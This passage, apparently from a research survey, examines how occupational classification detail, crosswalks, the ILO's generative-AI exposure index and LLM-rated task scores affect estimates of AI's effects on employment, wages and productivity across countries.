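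| Workers in the occupation | Respondents | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 920,000 | 400 | ±8% |
| 230,000 | 100 | ±16% |
| 57,500 | 25 | ±32% |
| 9,200 | 4 | ±80% |

Splitting an occupation into four equal parts doubles the margin of error for each part. The true margins are wider than the table shows, because some households do not respond and, according to Beech, response rates have fallen over the past decade. Averaging several months or years of data narrows the margins but mixes old information with new.

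A noisy headcount can still be better than none. Suppose 230,000 workers share a code, and a quarter of them are specialists who score 0.8 while the rest score 0.2. The code scores 0.35 overall, so a threshold count includes none of them. With separate codes, the count would be 57,500 specialists, give or take 32%, or about 39,000 to 76,000. Either end of that range is much closer to the truth than zero. If the two groups scored 0.40 and 0.45 instead, splitting the code would add noise and leave the count at zero. More detailed codes are therefore worthwhile for exposure research mainly where the groups' scores are far apart.

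Confidentiality also limits how much detail agencies can publish about occupations. Suppose a state has 40 biomechatronics technicians and 35 of them work at one plant. Publishing their average wage would nearly reveal what that plant pays them. Agencies promise not to reveal what an individual employer or household told them, so they withhold such figures or combine them with others. Finer codes lead to more withheld figures, and researchers who drop those occupations lose the workers that the finer codes were meant to show.

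The agencies handle the trade-off partly by varying the level of detail. SOC guidelines call for the most detailed code possible but allow each agency to publish broader groups if its data cannot support finer ones. For example, the bureau's table of multiple jobholders omits rates for any group of fewer than 75,000 people, so it would not show a rate for the 57,000 pharmaceutical maintenance workers even if they had their own code.

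Statistical agencies also have reason to wait before adding a code. Brookings acknowledges that official statistics are designed mainly for consistency, which is a strength for many purposes. It also describes colleges that set up courses for electric vehicle fleet technicians, then closed or changed them when the local jobs did not appear. Adding a code for every promising title would leave some codes almost empty and break employment series for no lasting gain.

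Brookings proposes that the agencies publish an experimental series on new jobs, based on job adverts, alongside the official figures. Its main evidence that adverts can give early warning is the case of nuclear technicians. In August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that their employment would fall by 8% over ten years. Adverts for them rose by about 68% that year, and the bureau's next projection was 1% growth. One occupation is weak evidence, and adverts measure hiring rather than the number of people employed. The series could still give researchers a provisional headcount years before a new code exists, but someone would have to write a task list for the new job before anyone could score its exposure to AI.

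## Using the estimates in other countries

O\*NET describes American jobs, and few other countries have a comparable database. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) names Italy and Germany among the handful that regularly update detailed task data. Researchers elsewhere can use a crosswalk to map US scores to ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, or to a national one. They can instead score tasks written for ISCO-08 or for their own country's classification.

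### Carrying US scores over a crosswalk

*High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (2024) uses US exposure scores based on the text of patents and published under the 2010 SOC codes. It attaches them to the five-digit codes of Germany's occupational classification with a crosswalk. The study can then follow German workers from 2012 to 2019, but their scores still describe the tasks of American jobs.

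Many-to-many links are harder to handle. In these, a US code matches several foreign codes, and some of those also match other US codes. In an invented example, US bookkeeping clerks (0.44) match two ISCO-08 occupations, "accounting and bookkeeping clerks" and "accounting associate professionals". US accountants, with an assumed score of 0.70, match "accounting associate professionals" and "accountants". The associate professionals could then have any score from 0.44 to 0.70. The table applies four rules for handling these links to a country with 100,000 clerks, 200,000 associate professionals and 100,000 accountants.

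| Rule for the associate professionals | Their score | Average for all 400,000 | Workers in occupations at half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the clerks' score | 0.44 | 50.5% | 100,000 |
| Average the two scores equally | 0.57 | 57% | 300,000 |
| Weight by US headcounts (1 million clerks, 1.4 million accountants) | 0.59 | 58% | 300,000 |
| Use the accountants' score | 0.70 | 63.5% | 300,000 |

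The average changes by 13 points and the count triples. US headcounts are not enough to make the choice, because they cover everyone under each US code.

A crosswalk can also only give an occupation a score within the range of the codes it links. The ILO scored all three occupations directly and gave associate professionals 0.49, lower than both clerks (0.64) and accountants (0.51). Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), who report these scores in *Generative AI and Jobs*, reject O\*NET crosswalks for a broader reason. They consider it tenuous to assume that detailed occupations in the United States resemble those elsewhere, especially outside high-income countries.

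### The ILO's first index

The ILO's index takes the second approach. For the first version, *Generative AI and jobs* (August 2023), Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond had GPT-4 score the tasks that ISCO-08 lists for each four-digit occupation, from 0 if generative AI could not automate the task to 1 if it could do the task without a person. ISCO-08 has 3,265 task entries, or about eight per occupation, far fewer than O\*NET.

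Occupations whose tasks scored consistently high had "automation potential", and they employed 2.3% of the world's workers. Another 13% worked in occupations with "augmentation potential", where AI could take over some tasks but not others, and 16.2% were in a group between the two, labelled "the big unknown". The automation group made up 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues still cited both figures in their 2025 review.

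### The 2025 revision

The revised index began with a more detailed list. Poland's labour ministry maintains a classification of 2,541 occupations and 29,753 tasks. Each Polish occupation belongs to a single four-digit ISCO-08 code, so the researchers could combine the results without a many-to-many crosswalk. They then worked in five steps:

1. They drew a sample of 2,861 tasks, large enough to represent each of the nine broad ISCO-08 groups.
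2. They surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland. Each rated 35 tasks from their own broad group, from 0 to 100, for how far generative AI could automate them. After the team removed "don't know" answers and respondents who had skipped most questions, 52,558 ratings remained.
3. Experts from the ILO, the Polish research institute NASK and the ministry reviewed 608 of the tasks.
4. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini each proposed a final score for those 608 tasks after seeing both the workers' and the experts' ratings, and the team averaged the two. The models then scored the other 2,253 tasks, using similar reviewed tasks as a guide.
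5. To extend the scores to ISCO-08, the team gave GPT-4o the 50 highest-scoring tasks, the 50 lowest-scoring ones and the 30 most similar to the task in question. It scored all 3,265 ISCO-08 entries this way. The researchers reviewed 364 scores that had changed by more than 25% since 2023, and settled the 64 most disputed ones in a group discussion.

The expert review mattered a good deal because the survey mostly collected opinions rather than firsthand experience. About three-quarters of the respondents never or rarely used generative AI, and for 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar at work. Workers gave welding 0.43, for instance, while the experts gave it 0.05, which became the final score. For estimating a household budget, the workers' average was 0.37, and the experts' score of 0.64 became the final one.

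The revision also includes one of the better tests of whether more detailed task lists change exposure estimates. After scoring the ISCO-08 tasks, the team used the same system to score all 29,753 Polish tasks and averaged the scores by four-digit occupation. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.92, so using roughly nine times as many tasks left the ranking of occupations much the same. Because one model with one set of reference scores produced both sets, the test shows that the wording of the task list made little difference, but not that the scores are right. It also doesn't measure differences among the Polish occupations that share an ISCO-08 code (six per code on average).

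Neither classification records how often workers do a task or how much it matters, so the index weights all tasks equally.

### How the exposure bands work

The 2025 index sorts occupations by the mean and the standard deviation (SD) of their task scores. Only the four "gradients" count as exposed.

| Band | Rule | Example (mean, SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | Mean at least 0.6, and mean minus SD at least 0.5 | Accounting and bookkeeping clerks (0.64, 0.07) |
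| Gradient 3 | Mean from 0.5 to 0.6 | Accountants (0.51, 0.08) |
| Gradient 2 | Mean from 0.4 to 0.5, and mean plus SD at least 0.5 | Accounting associate professionals (0.49, 0.13) |
| Gradient 1 | Mean below 0.4, and mean plus SD at least 0.5 | Car, taxi and van drivers (0.28, 0.23) |
| Minimal exposure | Mean below 0.5, and mean plus SD between 0.4 and 0.5 | Telecommunications engineering technicians (0.45, 0.04) |
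| Not exposed | All other occupations | Secondary school teachers (0.30, 0.07) |

The rule counts taxi drivers, with a mean score of 0.28, as exposed, but not telecommunications technicians, with a mean of 0.45. It is meant to catch jobs in which AI could do a few tasks well and the rest badly. If an occupation's scores are roughly normally distributed, about a sixth of its tasks, or one or two in a list of eight, score more than one standard deviation above the mean.

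The spread of task scores depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Take an occupation with six tasks scored 0.1 and two scored 0.7. Its mean of 0.25 and SD of 0.26 add up to 0.51, which puts it in Gradient 1. If an editor merges the two exposed tasks into one, the sum falls to 0.40 and the occupation is no longer exposed. Car, taxi and van drivers, who make up 1.6% of employment in Poland and 1.4% in Guinea-Bissau, are just as close to the threshold, with a sum of 0.51.

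### What changed between the versions

| | 2023 index | 2025 index |
|---|---|---|
| Highest group, share of world employment | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Other exposed groups | 29.2% | 20.5% |
| All exposed groups | 31.5% | 23.8% |
| Highest group, women in high-income countries | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| Highest group, men in high-income countries | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Mean score across occupations | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Estimated total exposure fell by a quarter while AI improved rapidly, but the mean score barely changed. The larger changes were in the spread of scores within occupations, which narrowed considerably, and in the definitions of the groups. A narrower spread raises the mean minus SD, which helps occupations qualify for the highest group. It also lowers the mean plus SD, which disqualifies occupations with low means. Both effects match the direction of the changes in the table.

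Clerical occupations scored lower than in 2023, because two years of experience had shown that people still do much of the work in tasks such as taking meeting notes. The first index had scored some of these tasks at 0.9. Web developers and database specialists scored higher as models became able to handle images, audio and multi-step work. The new index describes AI at the start of 2025, so it does not reflect what agents can do now.

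### Countries that report only broad occupations

The bands apply to four-digit occupations, but many countries' data are coarser. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a paper from the ILO and the World Bank, applied the 2025 index to 135 countries. They had survey records of individual workers for 49, with this much occupational detail:

| Digits of ISCO-08 | Countries | Examples |
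|---|---|---|
| Four | 26 | Mexico, Poland, Bangladesh, Mali |
| Three | 5 | India, Ethiopia |
| Two | 6 | Brazil, Argentina, Zimbabwe |
| One | 12 | Cambodia, Laos, United Kingdom, United States |

For the remaining countries, the paper used the ILO's two-digit employment tables. Only six of the 20 low-income countries have four-digit data (Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Rwanda, Togo and Zambia). Ethiopia has three-digit data, and the other 13 depend on the two-digit tables. The bottom row also includes rich countries, such as the United States, which is there only because the paper took its US records from PIAAC, the international survey of adult skills. A researcher who wanted finer US headcounts could use OEWS, but low-income countries often have no such alternative.

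For each country without four-digit data, an algorithm picks a similar "donor" country that has it. The algorithm compares countries by region, population, income per person, internet use and the share of workers in each broad occupational group. The researchers then calculate the donor's average exposure within each two-digit group and apply it to the other country's workers in the same group.

The result depends heavily on the donor when exposure scores vary widely within a group. In ISCO-08's group for sales workers, scores range from 0.24 for food service counter attendants to 0.61 for contact centre salespersons. In the group for business and administration associate professionals, they range from 0.23 for police inspectors to 0.63 for securities dealers.

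Suppose a country has five million workers, including one million sales workers who are all either shop assistants, who count as exposed, or food counter attendants, who do not. If four-fifths of the donor country's sales workers are shop assistants, the estimate is 800,000 exposed sales workers. If half are, it is 500,000, which lowers the exposed share of all workers by six percentage points. The average exposure score for sales workers changes much less, from 0.35 to 0.31.

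An error like that matters most where the exposed share is small. The 2026 paper estimates that about 15% of employment in low-income countries is exposed, while the ILO's own global model, using the same occupation scores, estimates 11%. The first figure is more than a third higher. For high-income countries the two estimates are 32% and 34%, a relative difference of only 6%. The differences come from the headcounts, the choice of countries and the methods for filling in missing detail, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes. The 135 countries exclude China, so they cover just 31% of employment in upper-middle-income countries.

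### The same code can cover different work

Using one score per occupation code in every country means assuming that a shop assistant does much the same job everywhere, and even perfect headcounts would not fix this. Shop assistants make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau. Nearly all of those in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau, but both groups get the same score.

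Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, tried to measure how workers' exposure differs between countries. They began with the ability-based scores of Felten, Raj and Seamans. Using American respondents to the PIAAC survey, they estimated how answers to 18 questions, such as how often a worker reads manuals or gives presentations, predict the abilities that O\*NET lists for the worker's occupation. They then applied those estimates to the answers of workers in 53 countries, so two workers with the same occupation code could get different scores. In the United States, the new scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the original ones across two-digit occupations. For 55 more countries without survey data, they predicted scores from national data such as income and internet use.

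With one score per occupation, average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 US standard deviations below the US level. With workers' own tasks, the gap was 0.8. Differences in tasks within occupations accounted for 78% of the variation between countries, and differences in the mix of occupations for 31%. (The two overlap, which takes off 9 points.)

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In the first version of the paper, *Workers’ exposure to AI across development* (2025), published seven months earlier, task content explained only about 47% of the variation. The surveys of most developing countries date from 2012 to 2014 and cover only towns and cities. Computer use has probably spread since then, which would narrow the gap, but adding rural workers would probably widen it.

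Lewandowski and his co-authors also find that computer use explains 24 to 45% of the variation in exposure between countries, more than any other factor. This is partly a result of the method, because a question about email helps determine most of the ability scores.

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler reached a similar conclusion with task surveys from 46 countries. Workers in poorer countries did less non-routine analytical work, even in highly exposed occupations. When the researchers predicted exposure from tasks instead of job codes, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, and Japan and Singapore rose. This confirmation is weaker than it looks because, to make the surveys comparable, the researchers estimated the other tasks of workers in the poorer countries from their answers about computer use. The adjustment therefore largely measures computer use again.

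Their results are more reassuring about using exposure scores from one country in another with a similar economy. In the seven countries with four-digit data (Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain), tasks varied with exposure in much the same way, although Chilean workers reported more interpersonal work at every level of exposure. Using Polish scores in Spain therefore looks much safer than using them in Ghana.

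The *Global Automation Atlas* used a language model to judge whether technology could feasibly take over each of 18,797 O\*NET tasks under the conditions of each of 124 countries. In low-income countries, 43.2% of task-and-country pairs were exposed according to the US label but not the local one, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. The median correlation with the US ranking of occupations was 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income ones.

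Those figures overstate the problem for AI exposure as the ILO defines it. The Atlas covers every kind of automation, and AI is central to only about 35% of the exposed tasks in the poorest countries. The Atlas also counts a task as exposed only if automation makes economic sense locally. But the local labels are still informative. In tests on countries that the researchers left out when fitting their models, the local scores predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries. Adding local AI scores to fixed ones improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23.

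### What this does to global estimates

Most global estimates still give each occupation the same exposure score in every country. *The Jagged Global Economy* combines such scores with employment data for 141 countries and finds Europe and Central Asia 50% more exposed than Sub-Saharan Africa. That gap reflects only differences in the mix of occupations, so allowing for differences in tasks within occupations would probably widen it. Lewandowski and his co-authors conclude that the International Monetary Fund's 2024 estimate and the ILO's 2023 index both overstated exposure in low- and middle-income countries because they ignored these task differences.

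A rough calculation shows how large the error could be. It defines highly exposed workers as those whose scores would put them in the top quarter of American workers, and it assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every country. If fixed scores put a country's average 0.5 standard deviations below the US average, they imply that 12% of its workers are highly exposed. If the true average is 0.8 below, only 7% are, so fixed scores would overstate the number of highly exposed workers by about 70%.

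The correction is largest for managers, professionals and technicians, so it affects comparisons of graduates across countries. With fixed scores, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found similar shares of graduates exposed in low-income countries (32.5%) and high-income ones (37.7%). Much of that similarity is assumed, because fixed scores give an accountant in Mali the same score as one in France. A government in a poorer country that wants to know how exposed its graduates are would learn more from a small survey of what its accountants, managers and technicians do at work than from a more detailed set of codes.

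## Testing which forecasts change

Forecasters usually put exposure scores into a regression or an economic model to estimate how many jobs AI will remove, whose pay will change or how fast productivity will grow. The classification strongly affects counts of workers at high risk, as the fall from 47% to 9% in the dispute over Frey and Osborne's estimate showed. Forecasts of employment, wages and productivity use the same scores in other ways, and a finer classification changes some of these forecasts a lot and others hardly at all.

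### One score per occupation in a regression

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on jobs by comparing occupations and fitting a line that relates exposure to the change in employment. The slope is the estimated effect. They usually give each worker their occupation's exposure score. If that score is the true average for the occupation's workers in the data, the slope is generally correct.

Suppose employment falls by 1 percentage point for every 0.1 of exposure. Half of a country's clerks have an exposure of 0.8 and half have 0.4, while all of its porters have 0.2. Employment falls by 8 points in the first half of the clerks, 4 in the second and 2 among porters. An economist who knows only the average exposures, 0.6 for clerks and 0.2 for porters, sees employment fall by 6 points among clerks and 2 among porters. That is 4 more points for 0.4 more exposure, which gives the correct rate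 of 1 point per 0.1 because the clerks' differences from their average cancel out. Statisticians call the error from using a group's average for each of its members Berkson error.

The cost is precision. If *b* is the share of the variance in exposure that lies between occupations, and exposure explains only a small part of the outcome, then roughly:

margin of error with occupation averages ÷ margin of error with individual scores = 1 ÷ √*b*

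In the British survey of workers, *b* was about 0.82, so the margin would be 10% wider, and a sample 22% larger would make up for it. In the UK Civil Service, profession and grade explained only about a ninth of the variance between roles, so the margin would be three times as wide, and the sample would need to be nine times as large. Real margins are wider than this formula implies, because even a payroll file with millions of people has only a few hundred occupation scores, and an event that affects one occupation tends to affect all its workers at once.

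The cancelling depends on the effect being linear in exposure. If employers cut only jobs with an exposure above 80%, the 20 workers at 90% in the earlier group A would be at risk, but the group's average of 42% would not show this.

Wrong codes, such as those that mixed up clerks and accountants, do a different kind of damage. If the score itself contains random error, the slope shrinks toward zero:

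estimated effect = true effect × variance of true exposure ÷ (variance of true exposure + variance of the error)

With a standard deviation of 0.21 for true exposure and 0.10 for the error, a true effect of 10 points looks like 8.2.

A finer classification can make exposure estimates more or less accurate. Its group averages describe individual workers more closely, but a coder with only "I do the accounts" to go on is more likely to pick the wrong code. The extra mistakes matter little if the neighboring codes have similar exposure scores.

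Errors that are related to exposure can also exaggerate an effect. Yin and Ogut give the general formula in *Who Uses AI?*:

estimated effect = true effect × λκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1)

Here λ is how much the score rises when true exposure rises by 1, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the random noise. With λ = 1 and κ = 4, noise shrinks the estimate to 80% of the true effect, as is usual. With λ = 0.4 and κ = 10, the estimate is 154% of the true effect. Scores compressed into a narrow range, like those built from 41 broad activities, can overstate the effect in this way because the same difference in employment corresponds to a smaller difference in score.

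### Employment by age

The best-known employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), divides workers by age and keeps the existing occupation codes. It uses records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by GPT-4's β scores from 2023 and tracks employment in each fifth for each age group.

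Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the gap disappears when all ages are pooled, since total employment grew by about 6% and employment in the most exposed fifth by about 4%.

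Exposure scores are assigned by occupation, so a 23-year-old clerk and a 50-year-old clerk get the same score even when the workers are grouped by age. Yet *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which measures exposure from job adverts, finds that it differs by seniority within an occupation. Using one score for all ages could therefore make age groups appear to respond differently to AI when they don't. Suppose employment falls by 3 points per 0.1 of exposure at every age, and an exposed occupation scores 0.6 against 0.2 elsewhere. If its juniors are really at 0.75 and its seniors at 0.55, juniors lose 16.5 points relative to other occupations and seniors lose 10.5. An economist using 0.6 for everybody would wrongly conclude that young workers respond more strongly to AI. This can't easily explain the whole payroll result, because experienced workers in exposed occupations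 would show no gap only if they were about as unexposed as workers in other occupations.

Estimates from the ADP payroll data also depend on how jobs are coded. ADP maps job titles to the 2010 SOC codes, so newer occupations such as data scientist fall under older codes. Titles are missing for roughly 30% of the sample. For the August 2026 revision, the team improved the table that links ADP's codes to the exposure scores and, where possible, filled in missing codes from the same worker's other records. The broad pattern remained, but the estimates that compare workers within the same firm became more sensitive to the choice of method. The revision is close to a test of how coding errors affect an employment estimate, but the team made both changes at once, so their effects can't be separated.

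The headline gap was 13% on data to July 2025 and 16% in the November 2025 version, both after adjusting for events affecting whole firms. The 19% figure has no such adjustment, so comparing it with the 13% would suggest that the gap widened by 6 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by 4 points in eleven months.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call the results descriptive. The employment gap shrinks when they account for education, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some periods before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger than in national surveys. Their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that this difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

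Earlier work on unemployment found much less. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, reported that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of US workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. They got similar trends when they repeated the analysis with five exposure measures, although two measures, both with ratings from language models, showed unemployment rising slightly faster among exposed workers, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. The payroll data run more than a year longer and track employment, which can fall without unemployment rising if young people stay in education or take other work.

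Eckhardt and Goldschlag also describe a case that no occupation score can capture, however detailed the occupation codes. Suppose AI takes over a third of a senior employee's tasks, and the firm gives that employee a junior colleague's work and lays off the junior colleague. The exposed worker keeps their job, and someone in a less exposed occupation loses theirs.

### Employment by seniority and employer

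In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues applied the payroll study's design to online résumés from large employers, 3,907 in the United States and 2,150 in the European Union. They compared employment across fifths of AI exposure within the same firm and month. By October 2025, employment of junior staff, one level above entry, had fallen in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed by about 5% in the United States and about 4% in Europe.

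The researchers then looked within single occupations. Among customer service representatives, entry-level and junior employment contracted in both regions. At the next level of seniority, it grew in Europe and showed no clear change in the United States. Averaging across a fifth of all occupations hides this pattern. But the researchers also changed the sample and the statistical model between the two analyses, so finer occupational categories are not the only reason the results differ.

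Their comparison of three scoring methods better isolates the effect of the method, because the companies (the 30 in the Dow Jones index) and the workers stay the same. The table shows the change in junior employment from October 2022 to October 2025.

| Scores | Least exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 β, equal task weights | −5.4% | −9.2% | 3.9 |
| 2023 β, weights for working time | −6.9% | −10.3% | 3.3 |
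| Tone of news coverage, weights for working time | −1.9% | −12.4% | 10.5 |

Using better task weights barely changed the gap, but using a different source of scores tripled it. The team chose the news-based scores for its main analysis partly because they put the fifths in the clearest order, from the smallest decline to the largest. The 10.5 figure is therefore a poor test of whether those scores measure exposure well.

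In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured each occupation's exposure separately at each employer. They used language models to find people in résumé data who were applying AI and to identify what each application did. They compared descriptions of these applications with O\*NET's tasks, assuming that AI substitutes for the tasks it resembles, and scaled the result by the number of AI staff at the firm.

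Their model summarizes an occupation's exposure with two numbers:

- **The mean** is the average exposure of its tasks. A customer service chatbot affects nearly everything a service agent does, so the mean is high.
- **The dispersion** is how concentrated the exposure is in a few tasks. A system that files expense reports affects one duty, and workers can put the time saved into others.

A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's mean exposure to AI lowered its share of the firm's employment by about 14%, while the same increase in the dispersion of exposure raised it by about 8%. Firms that adopt AI tend to be growing anyway, so the researchers replaced each firm's actual AI staffing with a prediction based on the growth of AI staff at the companies it usually hires from.

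An ordinary exposure score averages over an occupation's tasks and ignores the dispersion in their exposure. Merging occupation codes can also create dispersion that no worker's job has. Suppose AI can do both of the tasks in one job and neither of the tasks in another. Neither job has any dispersion, and workers in the exposed job have no safe tasks to shift to. A merged code lists four tasks, half of them exposed, as though every worker could shift to the safe half. A forecast that used both the mean and the dispersion would then understate the threat to the exposed workers. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) argues more generally that averaging task scores into occupation risk over-predicts displacement in some jobs and under-predicts redesign in others, but does not measure how often this happens.

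The study by Hampole and colleagues also has limits as evidence on resolution. Its data end in 2023, so they mostly cover machine learning before chatbots. It uses the same O\*NET task list at every firm, so the extra detail concerns which AI a firm uses, and two clerks at one firm still have the same score. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.5% relative to the least exposed. The difference slightly reversed once the researchers accounted for the growth of firms that use AI. Employment in some food preparation jobs fell relative to other occupations, even though these jobs had almost no exposed tasks, because their employers did not use AI and grew more slowly.

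Danish data also suggest that the employer matters. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms was 11% further below its previous trend than employment at non-adopters. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. Hiring was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below elsewhere. The shrinking firms employ too few people to affect national employment, so a forecast based on occupation scores and national headcounts would miss their decline, however detailed its occupation codes.

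Job adverts allow a rough comparison of occupation-level and task-level estimates. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which covers 750 million Chinese adverts, links higher exposure to falling demand, with a slope of −1.33 across occupations and −0.83 across tasks. The 95% range for the occupation slope is about −2.2 to −0.4 (standard error 0.46), which includes the task slope. The paper also warns that the two estimates use different outcomes, denominators and weights. More usefully, it finds that the decline in exposed work came from employers advertising fewer jobs in exposed occupations, while the exposure of each occupation's tasks changed little. A forecast of Chinese demand based on occupation scores would therefore have captured most of the shift.

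### Wages of individual workers

Exposed occupations tend to pay more. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared five exposure measures with median pay and found correlations of up to 0.54. These correlations don't imply that the people in those occupations will gain or lose together.

In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) model what happens when AI takes over some of a job's tasks and workers spend their time on the rest. In a simplified version of their model, two lawyers each spend half the week on documents and half on clients, and each lawyer's pay equals the average of their skill at the two.

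| | Skill with documents | Skill with clients | Pay before | Pay after AI does the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Lawyer 2 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 12 |

The average stays at 10, but one lawyer loses 20% and the other gains 20%. (The example ignores changes in the price of legal work and the option of changing jobs, and the full model includes the second of these.)

To put numbers on skills that nobody observes directly, Freund and Mann worked in four steps:

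1. They grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories.
2. They used a language model to estimate how each occupation divides its time among the categories, and checked the results against workers' time diaries.
3. They estimated how workers' skills vary from their pay and their choices of occupation in a long-running US survey. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, for instance, the engineering wage reveals coding skill, and the economist's wage then reveals writing skill.
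4. They let AI take over the categories that the 2023 exposure scores rate highest, mainly information processing.

Average pay in the most exposed occupations rose largely because different people now worked in them. People who had chosen office jobs because they were good at processing information left and took large pay cuts. Colleagues who were better with customers or at coordinating work stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who moved into these occupations after AI removed the tasks that had kept them out.

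Finer occupation codes would improve a wage forecast only if they separated workers by skill. A code for "document lawyers" might do that, but most jobs combine many kinds of work. In the model's data, workers spend more than half their time on a single category of work in only 2% of occupations. Workers' skills also vary more in tasks exposed to language models than in tasks exposed to industrial robots, so occupation averages are a worse guide to the effects of AI than to those of robots.

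Several of the model's assumptions affect this projection. It holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, which leaves out the possibility that cheaper legal work lowers all lawyers' fees. Its skill estimates come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, whose members are now in their sixties, and younger workers may combine skills differently.

Observed pay has moved little so far. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that adjustment in the payroll data was mainly in employment, not base pay, and Bonin and colleagues found no response in Danish wages. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, report that AI's positive effect on US wage growth has weakened since language models arrived. They also find that highly exposed workers increasingly switch activities without changing jobs, as Freund and Mann's account of changing tasks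 would predict. Flat average wages are equally consistent with no effect and with large gains and losses that cancel out. Distinguishing the two would require tracking individuals' pay and tasks before and after AI.

### Productivity

The best-known productivity forecast, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), uses exposure scores but does not try to say which workers are affected. It applies a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that says how much a cost saving in one part of the economy adds to total productivity. The answer is the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. The calculation had four steps:

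1. About 19.9% of US work, weighted by pay, was exposed according to the scores of Eloundou and colleagues.
2. About 23% of that would be worth automating within ten years. This came from a study of the cost of computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of work.
3. Experiments with writers and customer support staff suggested a saving of about 27% of labor costs. Labor makes up a little over half of all costs, so the saving on total costs was about 14.4%.
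4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of about 0.66% over ten years in total factor productivity, the output produced from a given amount of labor and capital.

Acemoglu then lowered the figure to about 0.53%, arguing that AI had been tested on easy tasks and that later ones would be harder. The estimate describes the AI of 2023, and its inputs are now out of date.

Step 1 is an average, so merging codes leaves it unchanged if the codes are weighted by pay. Suppose one occupation has a wage bill of $60 billion, 20% of it exposed, and another has a wage bill of $40 billion, 70% of it exposed. Together, 40% of their pay is exposed. If an analyst instead weighted them by headcount, with 1.2 million workers in the first and 0.4 million in the second, the exposed share would be 32.5% and the forecast would be almost a fifth too low. Bouquet and Sheffi found that 36% of labor input but 41%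 of pay was exposed, so using the pay share instead of the labor share raises a forecast of this kind by about 14%.

Finer occupation codes change a forecast of AI's cost savings if savings are largest where exposure is highest, because the forecast multiplies average exposure by average savings. Take two specialties with equal wage bills. In one, 80% of the work is exposed and AI saves 30% of the cost of that work. In the other, 20% is exposed and AI saves 10%. The true saving is (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 2, or 13% of the combined wage bill. An analyst who merges the specialties multiplies an average exposure of 50% by an average saving of 20% and gets 10%. Weighting the average saving by exposed pay corrects the error, but the analyst must know the saving in each specialty to do so.

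The replies to Acemoglu changed the inputs to his formula but kept the same occupation categories. Later in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the formula with other estimates of exposure, adoption and cost savings. They estimated a productivity gain of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Their median for one year was about the same as Acemoglu's total for a decade.

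Another objection is that adding up savings on today's tasks leaves out other gains. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity growth at firms that invest in AI to "organization capital", the lasting knowledge of how to produce efficiently that a firm gains by doing the work. Adding tasks to the list would not capture this knowledge either.

### Errors from the scores themselves

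The choice of AI model that rates the tasks can matter more than the choice of codes. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models apply the 2023 rubric to identical tasks. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement on labels was as low as 57%. The estimated effect on individual workers' employment varied by a factor of 2.4 depending on which scores were used. Across counties, one set of scores linked exposure to significant job losses, while another linked it to a small gain that could be due to chance. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) reports that GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 put between 14% and 51% of occupations in the high direct exposure group.

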